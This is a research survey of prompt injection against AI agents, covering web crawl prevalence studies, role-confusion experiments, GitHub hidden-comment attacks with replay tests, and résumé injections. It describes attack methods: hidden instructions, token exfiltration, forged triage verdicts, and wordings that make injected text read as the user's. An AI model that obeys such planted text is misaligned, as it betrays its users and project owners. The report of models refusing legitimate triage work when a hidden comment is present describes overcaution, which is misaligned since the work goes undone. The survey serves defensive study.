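# Attacks that AI agents meet on the open web, and how well red teaming represents them

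## What AI agents read, and two ways to describe the danger

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by reading outside content and taking actions such as clicking, running commands or sending messages. It reads web pages, code repositories, emails and shared documents, and people other than its user write most of that material. Some of them include an *indirect prompt injection*, which is text written so that any agent that reads it will treat it as an instruction. They include thieves, sellers promoting a product, site owners trying to drive off automated visitors, and pranksters. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found such text on thousands of public pages.

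A user might ask an agent to compare cordless vacuum cleaners across twenty pages and recommend one. The software around the model first sends it the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to open a page. The software fetches the page, converts it to text and adds that text to the end of the model's input, labeled as tool output. The model then runs again on the whole input and outputs a request for the next page. By the twentieth page, the user's own words are a sentence or two in a very long input, and nearly all the rest comes from manufacturers, shops, reviewers and anonymous commenters. If one reviewer has added a line telling AI assistants that they must recommend a particular vacuum cleaner, that line is now in the same input as the user's request.

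Users can watch this happen in Firefox. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) includes the prompt that the browser builds when someone clicks its summary button. The prompt starts with a statement that the user is on a certain page, followed by the page's title, the page's text between two tags, and a request for a concise summary. The page's author controls both the title and the text.

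Other software passes on more, or uses a different format. Khodayari and colleagues list four common forms: plain text without markup, the page's HTML source, the raw server response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. The choice matters because white letters on a white background survive the conversion to plain text, and nothing in the plain text shows that a human visitor would not have seen them.

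Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried seven agentic browsers (browsers with an agent attached) in January and February 2026. All of them read text that the user would have to scroll down to see. On other points the products disagreed:

| Browser agent | Read hidden page elements | Read embedded frames from other sites, such as ads | Typed into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | no | no | no |
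| ChatGPT Atlas | yes | no | only after switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | no | yes | yes |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | yes |
| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | no | yes | yes, except passwords |

So an injection inside an advertisement would have reached the model in Comet but not the one in Edge. The tests were simple, and vendors change their products often. A "no" may also reflect a model's trained reluctance, which a better-worded request could overcome. The tests could not always distinguish this reluctance from a hard limit in the software.

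### Why the label does not hold

A language model takes in instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Older software can separate commands from data more firmly. In an SQL injection attack, for example, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", and concludes that nobody may ever fully fix the vulnerability. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the problem to one in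 the old telephone network, which carried control signals and voices on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Phone companies fixed that by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

Developers use special markers to label which parts of a model's input came from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to give tool output less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these labels work in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then put text that reads like a user's message into the slot for tool output, and found that the wording outweighed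 the label. In four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifier rated that text 76–88% likely to be the user's, and never more than 20% likely to be tool output.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% when the injected command registered as least user-like to 70% when it registered as most user-like. The largest commercial models may separate roles better than these four do, but outsiders cannot check this with the same probe because it requires access to a model's internals.

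### What changes when the model can act

If the vacuum-cleaner agent can only answer, the harm from the reviewer's line is a worse recommendation. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, an apartment search in which the agent recommends a doctored listing over better ones. It also describes an agent that a user has told to deal with the night's email. One of the emails contains an injection, and the agent finds the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker. Both attacks use the same trick, but the second does more harm because the email agent has access to private records and a way to send them out.

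OpenAI's later post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) states this as a rule. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. David C recommends that designers assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Roesner and Kohlbrenner built a working example of an attack on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. The same-origin policy in browsers normally prevents one website from reading another's content. The researchers' test page embedded a frame from a second site and contained a prompt injection. When asked for a summary, the agent copied the frame's contents into a form on the page, which automatically sent them to the page's owner. The attack worked without breaking the same-origin policy because the agent could read both sites and type into one of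 them.

Developers respond partly with *safeguards*, protections added around a model, such as a filter, a monitor or a request for the user's confirmation. A safeguard can stop the bank statements from being sent even when the model has been deceived by the email. Safeguards help much less with the apartment search, where the harm is in the answer itself.

### From a translation prank to agents with browsers

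The weakness predates AI agents. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble privately reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to print a taunt instead. A day later, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string, and Willison hoped for an interface that would accept the two separately. By April 2023, Willison had added a note calling that fix extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures then in use.

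In these early cases the attacker typed directly into the system. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, in which the attacker leaves instructions in material that someone else's system will later retrieve. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, whose sidebar could read whatever page the user had open, including text invisible to the user. They also distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker puts the instructions on a public page, from active delivery, where the attacker sends them, for instance by email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox.

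Agents that operate a browser, or run commands in a shell (a computer's text interface), came into wide use over 2025 and 2026. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its security chief called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (statement reproduced by Willison). Early attacks could be as crude as a direct order edited into a Wikipedia article, and OpenAI reports that newer models mostly resist those. Effective attacks now look more like the deceptions that work on office staff. Outside researchers reported one in 2025 that was written as a routine email about a restructuring and worked half the time in testing. Agents were still vulnerable in July 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, all through the same flaw.

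### Ordinary use and the determined attacker

How often an agent meets attacks in ordinary use, and what happens when it does, is a separate question from whether a determined attacker can make it fail. The two questions need different evidence and can have opposite answers, though people often treat them as one question about whether agents are safe. OpenAI addressed both in November 2025, when it said that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to a significant degree and that it expected adversaries to put significant time and resources into it.

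*Ambient load* is the attacks and manipulative content that an agent meets in ordinary use, from authors who did not single out that agent or its user. It depends on *prevalence*, the share of pages, sites or items that carry an injection, and *exposure*, how often an agent reads such content. Exposure depends on where the agent goes and what its software passes to the model. Prevalence and exposure can differ widely. For example, an injection in a server's technical headers adds to prevalence but not to the exposure of an agent that receives only the page's text.

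A *targeted attack* is written for one particular agent, product or user, usually after studying it. Developers look for weaknesses to such attacks by *red teaming*, which means having people or programs attack a system on purpose to test it. The hardest tests involve an *adaptive attacker*, who sees how the system responds and changes the attack until it works. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues for this kind of testing in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to their targets. Participants in the competition successfully attacked all 13 models they faced.

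Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, which can mean either the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wants or the share of scenarios in which it does so within a stated number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who adapts should do better, because they can learn from each failed try.

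The two answers can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the vacuum-cleaner agent handles 100,000 shopping tasks a month and reads twenty pages for each, or two million pages in total. If one page in 10,000 carries an injection that reaches the model, the agent meets 200 a month. Most are old and clumsy, and it follows 1 in 100. That makes two bad outcomes in 100,000 tasks, which most shops would accept. Then the shop hires a tester, who studies the agent for a week and, after forty failed attempts, finds a wording that gets it to hand over a customer's address nine times in ten. Both findings are correct, and the shop could reasonably keep using the agent for recommendations but remove its access to addresses.

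Ye and colleagues found something close to this gap in an experiment. They ran 100 attacks on agents that were summarising a web page and could access a private file. A standard injection succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except a small one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. After the researchers redesigned the attack around the weakness they had found, it succeeded 56–70% of the time on all the models. They conclude that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but still could not tell who was speaking. Such a model will appear to resist attacks on the open web as long as attackers keep reusing old text.

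An agent that withstands experts' attempts to cause a given harm should rarely suffer that harm in ordinary use, because experts can copy any attack that works on the open web. The agent can still do badly in ordinary use if testers score only dramatic harms, such as stolen files, when its everyday problem is a steady bias in its recommendations.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) made the same division for internet crime. It separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many users they reach, from targeted ones, which take effort for each victim and so are profitable only against people with unusually much to lose. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may open the occasional bank account, although learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. *Security,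 Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) calls the rule that a defender must block every possible attack entirely inappropriate to mass, profit-driven crime, but accepts it for high-assurance settings. This reasoning applies to agents only in part. It assumes that studying a victim takes effort, and AI models may be making that much easier. Many users also share the same few agents, so the work of attacking one product can be reused against all its users.

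The difference between ambient and targeted attacks is a matter of degree. David C describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV instructing the screening software to approve the candidate for interview. This is more targeted than a prankster's web page, because the applicant has a purpose and a kind of system in mind and sends the file to chosen employers. But the applicant probably does not know which model will read the CV, has not studied it, and gets only one try.

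Evidence about ordinary use comes from crawls of the public web, counts on code-hosting and recruitment sites, security companies' telemetry, decoy systems and reported incidents. Most evidence about determined attackers comes from red-teaming competitions and developers' pre-release tests. *Replay tests* link these two kinds of evidence by testing models, under controlled conditions, on injections found in real use.

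## Crawls that search the public web for hidden instructions

The broadest evidence on ambient load comes from searches of the public web, and the main searches all use the archive published by Common Crawl. This nonprofit runs a program that visits billions of pages, and it publishes a new snapshot of them about once a month. The July 2026 snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.5 million hosts (named servers, such as shop.example.com). Anyone can download the files and search them for text addressed to AI systems.

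### Finding 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion

Khodayari and colleagues published the most detailed search in April 2026. It covered about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for set phrases because software that judges the meaning of a text would have cost too much at that scale. They collected known attack wordings from research papers, industry reports and blog posts, then swapped in synonyms to expand the list to 3,963 phrases. For example, a phrase about ignoring earlier instructions also yielded versions about forgetting earlier commands. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which checks a document for every phrase in a single pass, and the search took 50 parallel workers about four weeks.

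The crawl produced 27,860 matches, but more than half were false alarms, such as articles about prompt injection and programming tutorials that quoted attacks. The researchers grouped matches that had the same phrase, surroundings and position on the page. They read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn the usual kinds of false alarm, then worked through the rest, opening representative pages in a browser. They kept a match only if the text functioned as an instruction to an AI system, rather than quoting or explaining one. Two reviewers split the work and cross-checked 200 entries from each other's share. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

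The reviewers did not check matches in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before a page. They counted all of these matches as real because such phrases are very unlikely to appear in a header by accident. As trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out, the largest group of finds was therefore checked least. The assumption is reasonable, but it means that phrases from a security researcher's test server would also be counted as real.

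### Eight pages per million

Dividing 9,676 pages by 1.2 billion addresses gives about 8 pages per million, or one in 124,000.

A rate of 13 per million, which is also cited, is too high because it includes instances found outside the crawl. Khodayari and colleagues supplemented the crawl with Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find internet-connected machines by scanning numerical addresses. These services supplied 3,346 more snapshots, all of which already matched at least one phrase, and nearly all were confirmed. That brought the collection to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Dividing all 15,387 by the crawl's 1.2 billion gives 12.8 per million. Using only the crawl's 12,075 instances lowers the rate to 10.1. Some pages carry several instances, and counting each page once lowers it further to 8.1.

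trackr.live notes that the same mistake matters much more for hosts. The crawl found injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about 11 per million. Using all 2,042 hosts as the numerator would give 82 per million.

Even the correct rate depends on the choices of a few hundred site owners. A line in a site's page template appears on every page of the site, and the 285 hosts average 34 affected pages each. One injection, which asks for a story on some topic, appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts. Those two hosts account for more than one of the eight affected pages per million, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on whether it visits them.

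Khodayari and colleagues found hidden instructions concentrated on domains ranked between 100,000 and one million in popularity, with lower rates among the top 10,000. Job boards, web hosts and shopping sites had elevated rates even among popular domains, while banking and air travel sites had low rates.

### What the injections ask for

The researchers grouped the 15,387 instances by meaning and labelled each group by its apparent aim. An instance can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

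| Apparent aim | Instances | Share | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system's work | 8,894 | 57.8% | Print random numbers, or repeat a word without end |
| Protect content | 4,093 | 26.6% | Do not train on this text or reuse these personal details |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 20.1% | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | Drop the current task for another |
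| Promote something | 1,521 | 9.9% | Praise this product, cite this page, rank this candidate first |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

The attacks that worry security teams most are rare. Only 13 instances are meant to steal data. Another 157, counted under disruption, contain commands that would delete files or wipe a database if an agent ran them.

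Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but much of it may be self-defence. In the crawl, 81% of instances were in content that the site's operator controls, 18% were in third-party platform content such as job advertisements, and 2% were in user comments. An operator who asks visiting AI systems for random numbers is probably trying to spoil the data of a company that copies the site. One example in the collection combines such a request with terms for anyone who trains a model on the page. But the operator may not have written the text, since a hacker or a badly made plugin can also add text to a site. For the headers, trackr.live notes that the study has no breakdown by aim, so it remains an inference that most of them are defensive.

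Most authors also seem to copy from one another. After the researchers removed numbers, names and other variable parts, the 15,387 instances reduced to 363 templates. Of these, 54 cover 95% of all instances, and 144 appear only once. About 99% of instances explicitly tell the model to abandon its task. This uniformity makes the instructions easier to filter, but it is partly a result of the search method. The researchers searched largely for variations on "ignore previous instructions", which mostly finds instructions worded that way and misses those whose authors avoid the phrase.

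### Where the text sits, and whether an agent receives it

Visitors to these pages would rarely see the instructions. About 70% of instances are in places that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments in the page's code, and data meant for search engines. For the rest, the researchers opened each page in an automated browser in January 2026 and checked whether a visitor could see the text. Styling hid another 18% of the full collection, usually through low contrast, overlapping elements or a position outside the visible part of the window. Only 236 instances, or 1.5%, were plainly visible. The remainder had disappeared or were on pages that would not load. The contrast test counted text as hidden below a ratio of 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility minimum, so some of the text counted as hidden was probably pale but readable.

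Invisible text can still reach a model, depending on where it sits in the page. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) set up a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants. Four were in the ordinary page text, and all four reached the model, even though styling hid three of them from human readers. Converting the page to plain text removed the other two, which were in a code comment and an image's alternative text.

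Headers are the biggest case of this kind, with 7,887 instances, or 51% of the collection. The program that fetches a page uses the headers, for example to learn the file type, and often passes none of them to the model. In the collection, 5,325 pages carry an injection in the body. Even if all of them came from the crawl, the rate for an agent that receives only page bodies would be at most 4.4 per million. If the fetching program also strips out comments, metadata and embedded data, 3,276 pages remain, and the maximum falls to 2.7 per million.

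A later study, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), looked only at headers. Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for agents, scanned 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. Andrews counted every header written for an AI system, whatever its content, and found 7,959 sites that send one. Of these, 7,271 point agents to another resource, most often a file called llms.txt, which gives AI systems a short guide to the site. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

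Khodayari and colleagues found header injections on 1,640 hosts, far more than these thirty sites, but most of those hosts came from Censys and Shodan rather than the crawl, which found only 285 affected hosts of any kind. A single template, a request to repeat one fixed string forever, accounts for 1,018 hosts with about one page each. This looks like one server configuration copied many times, on machines that ordinary browsing would seldom reach.

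Andrews also tested whether headers reach a working agent. Three Claude models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as fetch pages. Routine jobs, such as checking whether a site was up, were enough to expose the models to the test headers. The models did not act on the headers by default. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed the headers in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because the user had given the site authority it would not otherwise have had.

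### How long injections stay up

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already carried an injection. The share was 77% for copies from six months earlier and 66% for copies from twelve months earlier.

These figures show the age of the injections that survived until the crawl, not how long a typical injection lasts. An injection that went up in March 2025 and came down in August could not be in an October sample, so long-lived injections are over-represented. The visibility check gives a rough idea of how quickly injections disappear. By January 2026, about three months after the crawl, 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone, often because a job listing had closed or a form had changed. A few of these may still have been on the page but not shown to the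 automated browser, although the researchers reloaded the pages in a normal browser to check. Operators seem to leave their own notices up for years, while injections in listings and forms disappear much sooner.

### Replaying the injections to 13 models

Khodayari and colleagues ran a replay test to see whether any of this text works. They drew 100 injections at random from the distinct wordings in their collection, each with a page on which it appeared. They prepared every page in four formats and asked 13 models to summarise each version, which made 5,200 runs. They then read each response to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising the page.

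Models complied most often when they received plain text. Some of the low rates for other formats come from runs that failed because the page was too long for the model's context window, the maximum input it can take. Failed runs don't show that a model resisted the instructions, so the last column below excludes them, using the study's rounded percentages.

| Page format | Followed the injection | Run failed | Followed, among runs that worked |
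|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Structured browser snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

So failures explain only a small part of the gap. The correction is probably incomplete, because the small models failed most often and were also the most likely to comply, so models that comply less are over-represented in the two long formats. The researchers think markup helps a model by showing that the text was hidden or sat in a comment, and that plain text removes those clues. An injection also makes up a smaller part of a longer input, which could have a similar effect. The test does not separate the two explanations.

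The three small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, complied most often, in 4.2% of all runs and 8.0% of runs on plain text. Large open models complied in 1.2% of all runs. Medium-sized models complied in 0.6%, as did the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. On plain text, the format that favours the attacker, these three groups complied in 2.4% to 3.4% of runs.

The closed models also pointed out the injection in 25% of runs, compared with 5% for the small models. In six runs, a model identified the injection but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

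These rates do not apply directly to agents in use. The sample gave each distinct wording equal weight, so a template found on thousands of pages counted the same as one found on a single page. Converting pages to plain text also removes headers and code comments. If any of the 100 injections came from those places, they were missing from the plain-text version, and 3.9% is too low for text that a model actually read. The models also had no tools and only one task, and complying usually meant writing something silly, so the test does not show whether a model that prints random numbers on request would also delete files.

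### Google's scan and two newer searches

Google described its own search of Common Crawl in a post of April 23, 2026. Like the academic team, its researchers found that most pages with suspicious phrases were teaching material about prompt injection. To narrow the results, they first searched for popular attack phrases. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and whether it looked out of place in the surrounding document. Finally, people reviewed the remaining passages.

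Google's results resemble those of Khodayari and colleagues. Google found pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and notices telling AI systems to stay away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Some instructions were meant to add useful context to AI summaries, which Google counts as benign. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and the destructive commands seemed to come mostly from individuals running experiments or playing jokes. Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, even though security researchers had published working examples in 2025.

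The best-known figure from the post is a 32% rise in malicious cases between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots, which Google takes as a sign of growing interest among attackers. But the post gives no counts or prevalence rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the rise means. An increase from 25 cases to 33 would be a 32% rise, as would one from 2,500 to 3,300, but the smaller increase could easily be chance or the work of one site owner with a page template. Google also does not state whether the figure allows for differences in size between snapshots, which range from two to three billion pages. The figure is weak evidence of a trend, and the other crawls cannot confirm it because each used a different method on a single snapshot.

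Two newer searches looked at llms.txt files, which are a natural place for an injection because site owners write them for language models to read. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* describes requesting the file from a random sample of about five million hosts, along with some hosts already known to have one. Common Crawl obtained 584,107 non-empty files, counting a longer variant of the format, and found prompt injections in "a few". In October, Signals Corps read the responses of 113,457 sites and found two with injection attempts, or about 18 per million sites. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that attackers have not taken up this channel. Attackers would have little reason to use it, since a study by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, cited by Common Crawl, found that 97% of the llms.txt files it examined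 were never requested.

### What a crawl misses

Khodayari and colleagues call their rate a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections, and their data misses several places where agents do much of their work. Common Crawl does not log in to anything, so it has no email, shared documents, customer-support systems or private workspaces. It also has little from Facebook, LinkedIn or X. Google reports that people have seen injections on social media, but has left them for a separate study. Large platforms need separate counts, such as the census researchers have made of GitHub.

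Common Crawl also skips sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay out. Owners who object to AI systems have good reason to ask this and are also the most likely to write defensive injections, so the crawl may undercount the group that dominates its results. An agent that ignores such requests would meet pages that no crawl-based study has counted.

A phrase list also misses any attack that uses none of its phrases, or whose author has encoded or broken up the text. An injection in Korean or Portuguese would probably match nothing. Nor can a phrase list find text inside an image, although an agent that works from screenshots would read it. How many attacks are missed in these ways is unknown. The header study offers slight evidence that the number is small, because Andrews began with anything addressed to AI, in 283 differently named headers, and still found only 30 sites with injections. However,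 headers are an unusual place for an injection, and a careful attacker who wanted to reach ordinary agents would use the page itself.

The hardest gap to close comes from sites that show different text to different visitors. A server can often recognise an AI agent from the way it identifies itself or behaves. It could give that agent an injection while showing a clean page to human visitors and Common Crawl's program, and no search of the archive would find the injection. Some sites already check for AI bots. Andrews found 139 that sent back a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's program as one.

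## Counts on GitHub and in job applications

Someone who plants an instruction on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, often knows which AI systems will read it, whereas the owner of a web page who hides one there usually cannot know whether any will. Anyone with an account can file an *issue* (a bug report or request) with a public project, or propose a change to its code, called a *pull request*. Many projects now run AI agents that read these as they arrive. Some agents sort and label new issues, which programmers call triage. Others review proposed code, or work inside the automated jobs that build and test the software. These agents often have an access token that lets them change the project, and sometimes shell access and the project's passwords.

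Recruitment is similar. Applicants write the résumés, and the employer's software reads them to help decide which ones a recruiter will look at. An attack can benefit an applicant even if the software has no passwords to steal, because the applicant only wants to change its answer.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that people cannot see but AI agents can. The researchers, from the security company Radware, downloaded every public issue and pull request created between June 1 and September 30, 2026, about 95 million items. The other 47.6 million items come from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, which extends the study back to August 2025 and adds comments. The log is incomplete and in August 2026 held only about 2% as many issues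 as the full download, so the study covers a small sample of comments.

The web crawls relied largely on lists of known attack phrases. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 such phrases. After they discarded the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false. Among the false matches, 53 were ordinary English, 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software meant to catch attacks.

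The researchers looked for hidden text instead. GitHub's text format allows comments that the site never displays but that an agent receives if it gets the raw text. After a filter removed routine markers left by other software, about 4.9 million items still contained such comments. Most were harmless, such as notes to human editors, so the researchers used a fast AI model to flag anything that might be aimed at an agent, then a stronger one to re-examine the flagged items with more context.

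| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by the fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by the stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after the check against project templates | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as aimed at AI agents | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

The template check removed 7,890 items, 60% of those the stronger model had kept. A project can supply a template for new issues or pull requests, and GitHub copies it into every new item, including any hidden guidance. One hidden line written by a maintainer can therefore appear in hundreds of items and look as if hundreds of strangers wrote it. Nakibly and Babo compared each hidden passage with every version of the project's templates since August 2025, and dropped items whose hidden text all came from a template.

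They then read all 5,251 remaining items. Many contained markers that looked like messages to an AI agent, so the researchers searched each project's code for whatever read them. They dropped 1,028 items because only ordinary software read the marker or because they found nothing that read it.

The stronger model's labels were least reliable for attacks. It labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but human review confirmed only 32 of those. It had given the other 11 real attacks milder labels. A study that relied on the model's labels alone would have reported about 24 times the real number of attacks and still missed about a quarter of the real ones. The human labels also involve judgement. A second reviewer independently labelled 243 items, but Nakibly and Babo do not report how often the two reviewers disagreed. They did publish a reason for every label, so others can check them.

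### What the hidden text is for

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. They exclude tests that people ran on their own agents and harmless probes openly marked as tests. By this definition, 43 of the 2,281 findings are attacks, which is about one attack per 3.3 million items.

Two thirds of the findings (1,519) are messages from a project to its own agents. In one project, an agent claims a job by posting a hidden marker, waiting eight seconds and reading the thread again, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the job. Another 374 steer what an AI system writes, for instance by telling an AI reviewer to comment in Japanese. The remaining 345 are defensive. Most of these tell contributors' agents to leave part of a form for a human to fill in. A few are traps, such as a request that automated agents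 add robot emojis to a title.

The friendly messages also create a weakness, because anyone who can comment can type the same marker. Forty-seven of these messages, in ten projects, record an approval or a skipped check. The researchers found no attacker copying a project's real markers, but they did not test whether the software that reads a marker checks who wrote it.

The rate of findings in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 per million in June 2026 to 15.4 in September. Nearly all of the increase came from projects' messages to their own agents, which rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million. All other findings together were about 5 per million in both months, although the rate was higher in August. The increase is not evidence that attackers have become more active. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and one account posted 11 of June's 15 on a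 single day.

A project's maintainers write its README, which serves as the front page, and visitors' agents read it. Among the two million most popular projects, 107 had hidden text for AI agents in the README. Only four of those READMEs contained attacks, and there were only two different attack texts, each found in two copies of a project. One told AI readers to buy a certain digital token, and the other told coding agents to carry out a long installation without asking the user for confirmation. Another 250,000 READMEs, from newly created projects, contained no attacks. Attackers seem to prefer issues, where outsiders can write and the project's own agents will read.

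### Who the attackers were after

Of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, 19 try to steal secrets, such as access tokens that the agent can read. Another 16 try to get the agent to do an unrelated task for the attacker, and eight try to falsify its verdict, for example by telling a triage agent that someone has already checked the issue. The most elaborate attack appeared in July 2026 in the project for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. It looked like an ordinary bug report to human readers, but a hidden comment for the agent that looks for duplicate issues described a fake maintenance mode and included a command. The command would have put a disguised copy of the project's access token where a later step might publish it.

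Many attackers targeted a particular agent. In 24 of the 43 attacks (56%), the text addresses an agent that the project itself runs, usually its triage agent. Nineteen (44%) are in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine (21%) name the agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests that the attacker had read the project's configuration. Eleven of the attacks are issues that one account filed in its own projects, telling any agent working on them to star and follow the account. Without those, 75% of attacks address a project's own agent and 59% are in the six companies' projects.

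These attacks blur the line between ambient and targeted. They turned up in a search of ordinary activity, but more than half of the attackers wrote for a specific project's agent, and some studied it first. Most were still far from adaptive. The clearest sign of adaptation came from one person who filed the same request twice and disguised its characters the second time. More attackers could adapt, because anyone can usually see the labels and comments that a triage agent leaves on a public project.

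Some attackers may be security researchers. Six attacks send data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran, and several projects offer rewards for reported flaws. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the same services could receive real secrets. By November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the text, and closing an issue leaves its text readable.

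### Replaying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 attacks to five models, which played the kind of agent the attacker had in mind. The models had four imitation tools, including one for running commands, and produced one response per item. They also received each item with its hidden comments removed. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model took the injected action when the comments were present and not when they were removed.

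| Model | Carried out the attack | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with hidden text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only partly. In one case it contacted the attacker's server and printed its environment variables, settings that can include passwords. It followed 4 of the 8 attempts to forge a verdict and 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of the eight attacks it followed targeted triage agents. A triage agent runs on every new issue, so its developers have a strong reason to choose a small, cheap model.

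The other four models may still be vulnerable, even though they followed none of the 43 attacks. A model that follows 5% of such attacks would have an 11% chance of following none of 43 if the attacks were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because 11 of the attacks are nearly the same. The test also stopped after one response, and real projects give their agents different instructions and defences.

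Sonnet gave no answer for 16 items and Opus for 22, so the attacks failed there but the legitimate work would not have been done either. The visible text seems to have caused some of these refusals, since 4 and 6 remained after the hidden text was removed. The rest suggest that a hidden comment can stop an agent from working even when it cannot take control. An attack success rate would not capture this, although someone could exploit it to stall a project's triage.

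Removing hidden comments reduced the number of successful attacks to zero, because all 43 attacks were in such comments. GitHub already removes hidden comments before its Copilot cloud agent reads an item. But removing every hidden comment also deletes the projects' own messages to their agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only when outsiders wrote it. Neither approach helps against attacks in visible text, which the census did not count.

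### Hidden text in résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés and reported hidden injections in about 1%. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company that took part in the study. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches candidates to jobs and cover July 2024 to November 2025. The rest came from employers' application systems and go back to 2019.

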